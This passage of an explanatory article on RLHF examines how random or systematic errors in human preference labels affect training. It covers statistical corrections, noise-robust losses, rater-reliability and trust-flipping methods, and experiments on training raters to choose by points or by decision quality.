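Standard training lost over 6 points at 10 percent, far more than the 0.9 points in Wu's experiment with random errors, though the models, data and training methods also differed. The quality of the AI's writing did not always fall as much. An AI judge preferred its answers to the untreated model's 67 percent of the time with clean data, and 64 percent of the time when 40 percent of choices were reversed. But on a second dataset, that figure fell from 87 to 34 percent when Xu and colleagues reversed only 10 percent of choices.

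### Correcting the data afterwards

If errors are random and the developer knows the error rate e, it can recover the true share as (recorded share − e) / (1 − 2e). With e = 0.1, a recorded 74 percent becomes 80 percent. But if the developer wrongly thinks e is 0.2, it gets 90 percent and a gap of 2.20, both further from the truth than the uncorrected figures. Golden questions would give only a rough estimate of e, because they have clear answers and raters may make more mistakes on closer pairs.

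Some methods don't require the developer to know e. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) uses training penalties designed to withstand random reversals. The penalty for predicting a choice and the penalty for predicting its opposite always add up to the same amount, so random reversals shrink the differences between models' expected penalties without changing which model has the lowest. One test used pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit was supposed to score higher, and reversed 10 to 40 percent of the choices at random.

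Correcting for random errors can make the estimate worse when the errors are concentrated in one group. In the example with 60 percent support for A, 18 percent of all raters misreport. A developer who knew this figure but assumed the errors were random would adjust A's share from 42 to 37.5 percent, further from the true 60. To get the right answer, the developer would have to know that only A's supporters were making mistakes.

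Xu and colleagues let the chance of a reversal vary from pair to pair. Their method estimates this chance from features such as length while training the AI. It gives no weight to a choice that seems as likely to be wrong as right, and it can reverse one that is probably wrong. The method did very well in the table above, but the simulated errors followed a regular pattern that depended partly on length, which the method could use. Errors caused by a misread payment rule may be harder to predict from the text.

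Other methods estimate how reliable each rater is. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) use pairs that several people have judged. Their method estimates the true preference for each pair, then estimates how often each rater departs from those preferences and in what way. It uses these error patterns to improve the preference estimates, and repeats both steps until the results settle. Pairs on which reliable raters disagree count for less in training, so a 3–2 split can have little more than half the weight of a unanimous vote. They report better results than standard training on alignment benchmarks.

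The method would probably not recover the preference of the 60 percent who prefer A, though. Since most recorded choices favour B, it could treat honest supporters of A as unreliable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests judging raters instead by their own consistency across time, wording and the order of the answers. But someone who always misreads the rule in the same way would look reliable, as with repeated questions.

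Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, go further and try to learn from raters who are consistently wrong. Their method gives each rater a trust value, which multiplies the score gap in the Bradley-Terry formula. A value near zero means that the rater's choices carry little information, and a negative value means that the method reverses them. This could help with a rater who had read the scale backwards.

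Reversing every score and every trust value leaves all the predicted choices the same, so it's impossible to tell from the choices alone which version is right. In effect, the method assumes the majority is right. In simulations, it found the right direction in all 200 runs with three reliable raters and one who reversed every preference, but never with one reliable rater and three who reversed. If most raters misread a payment rule in the same way, this method could end up "correcting" the few who understood it.

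*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives every comparison its own reliability weight, so it can handle a rater who is careful on some pairs and careless on others. But this creates as many weights as comparisons, so the data could fit almost any conclusion. The method therefore assumes that most comparisons are reliable.

All these methods need some outside information or an assumption about who is right. Keeping a random group of raters on flat pay for comparison would at least show whether a bonus was affecting the data.

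### Training raters to fit the formula

A developer could teach raters to choose in the way the formula assumes, instead of changing the formula to suit raters. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), using a simple game in which a vehicle earns points for collecting coins and reaching a goal. People watched two short clips and chose the better one.

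When people compare two clips, one might end with more points while the other shows better decisions about how to reach the goal. Many algorithms assume that people choose by points, but people often judge the decisions instead, and the algorithm then draws the wrong conclusion from an honest choice. The researchers tried several ways to move people towards choosing by points or by decisions.

| What the researchers changed | Aiming for choices by points | Aiming for choices by quality of decisions |
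|---|---|---|
| Showed the relevant figure for each clip | Clear shift | Clear shift |
| Taught people the rule | Clear shift | Clear shift |
| Taught the rule, then used a different game | Clear shift | No clear shift |
| Reworded the question | Small shift | No clear shift |

The first method had about 40 people in each group, but the others had only 9 or 10. Teaching people to judge the quality of decisions also helped the algorithm learn the game's true scoring system. Teaching them to choose by points made the algorithm do worse in the original game, even though people followed the rule more closely. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think the training in decision quality failed to carry over to a new game because it was tiring. People had to learn a calculation and then a second game, and they said they had more trouble concentrating.

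In a version of the game with chance events, one reworded question clearly moved people towards a rule other than the one the researchers intended. A developer would therefore need to test new instructions before using them with all its raters.

The two rules hardly differ when a rater compares single answers, so this kind of training would probably matter more for long conversations or for AI agents on multi-step tasks. A rater might see one agent finish a task by luck and another make sensible decisions but fail. Even if she understood the payment rule perfectly and reported her preference honestly, the developer would misread it if the algorithm assumed she was judging only the result.
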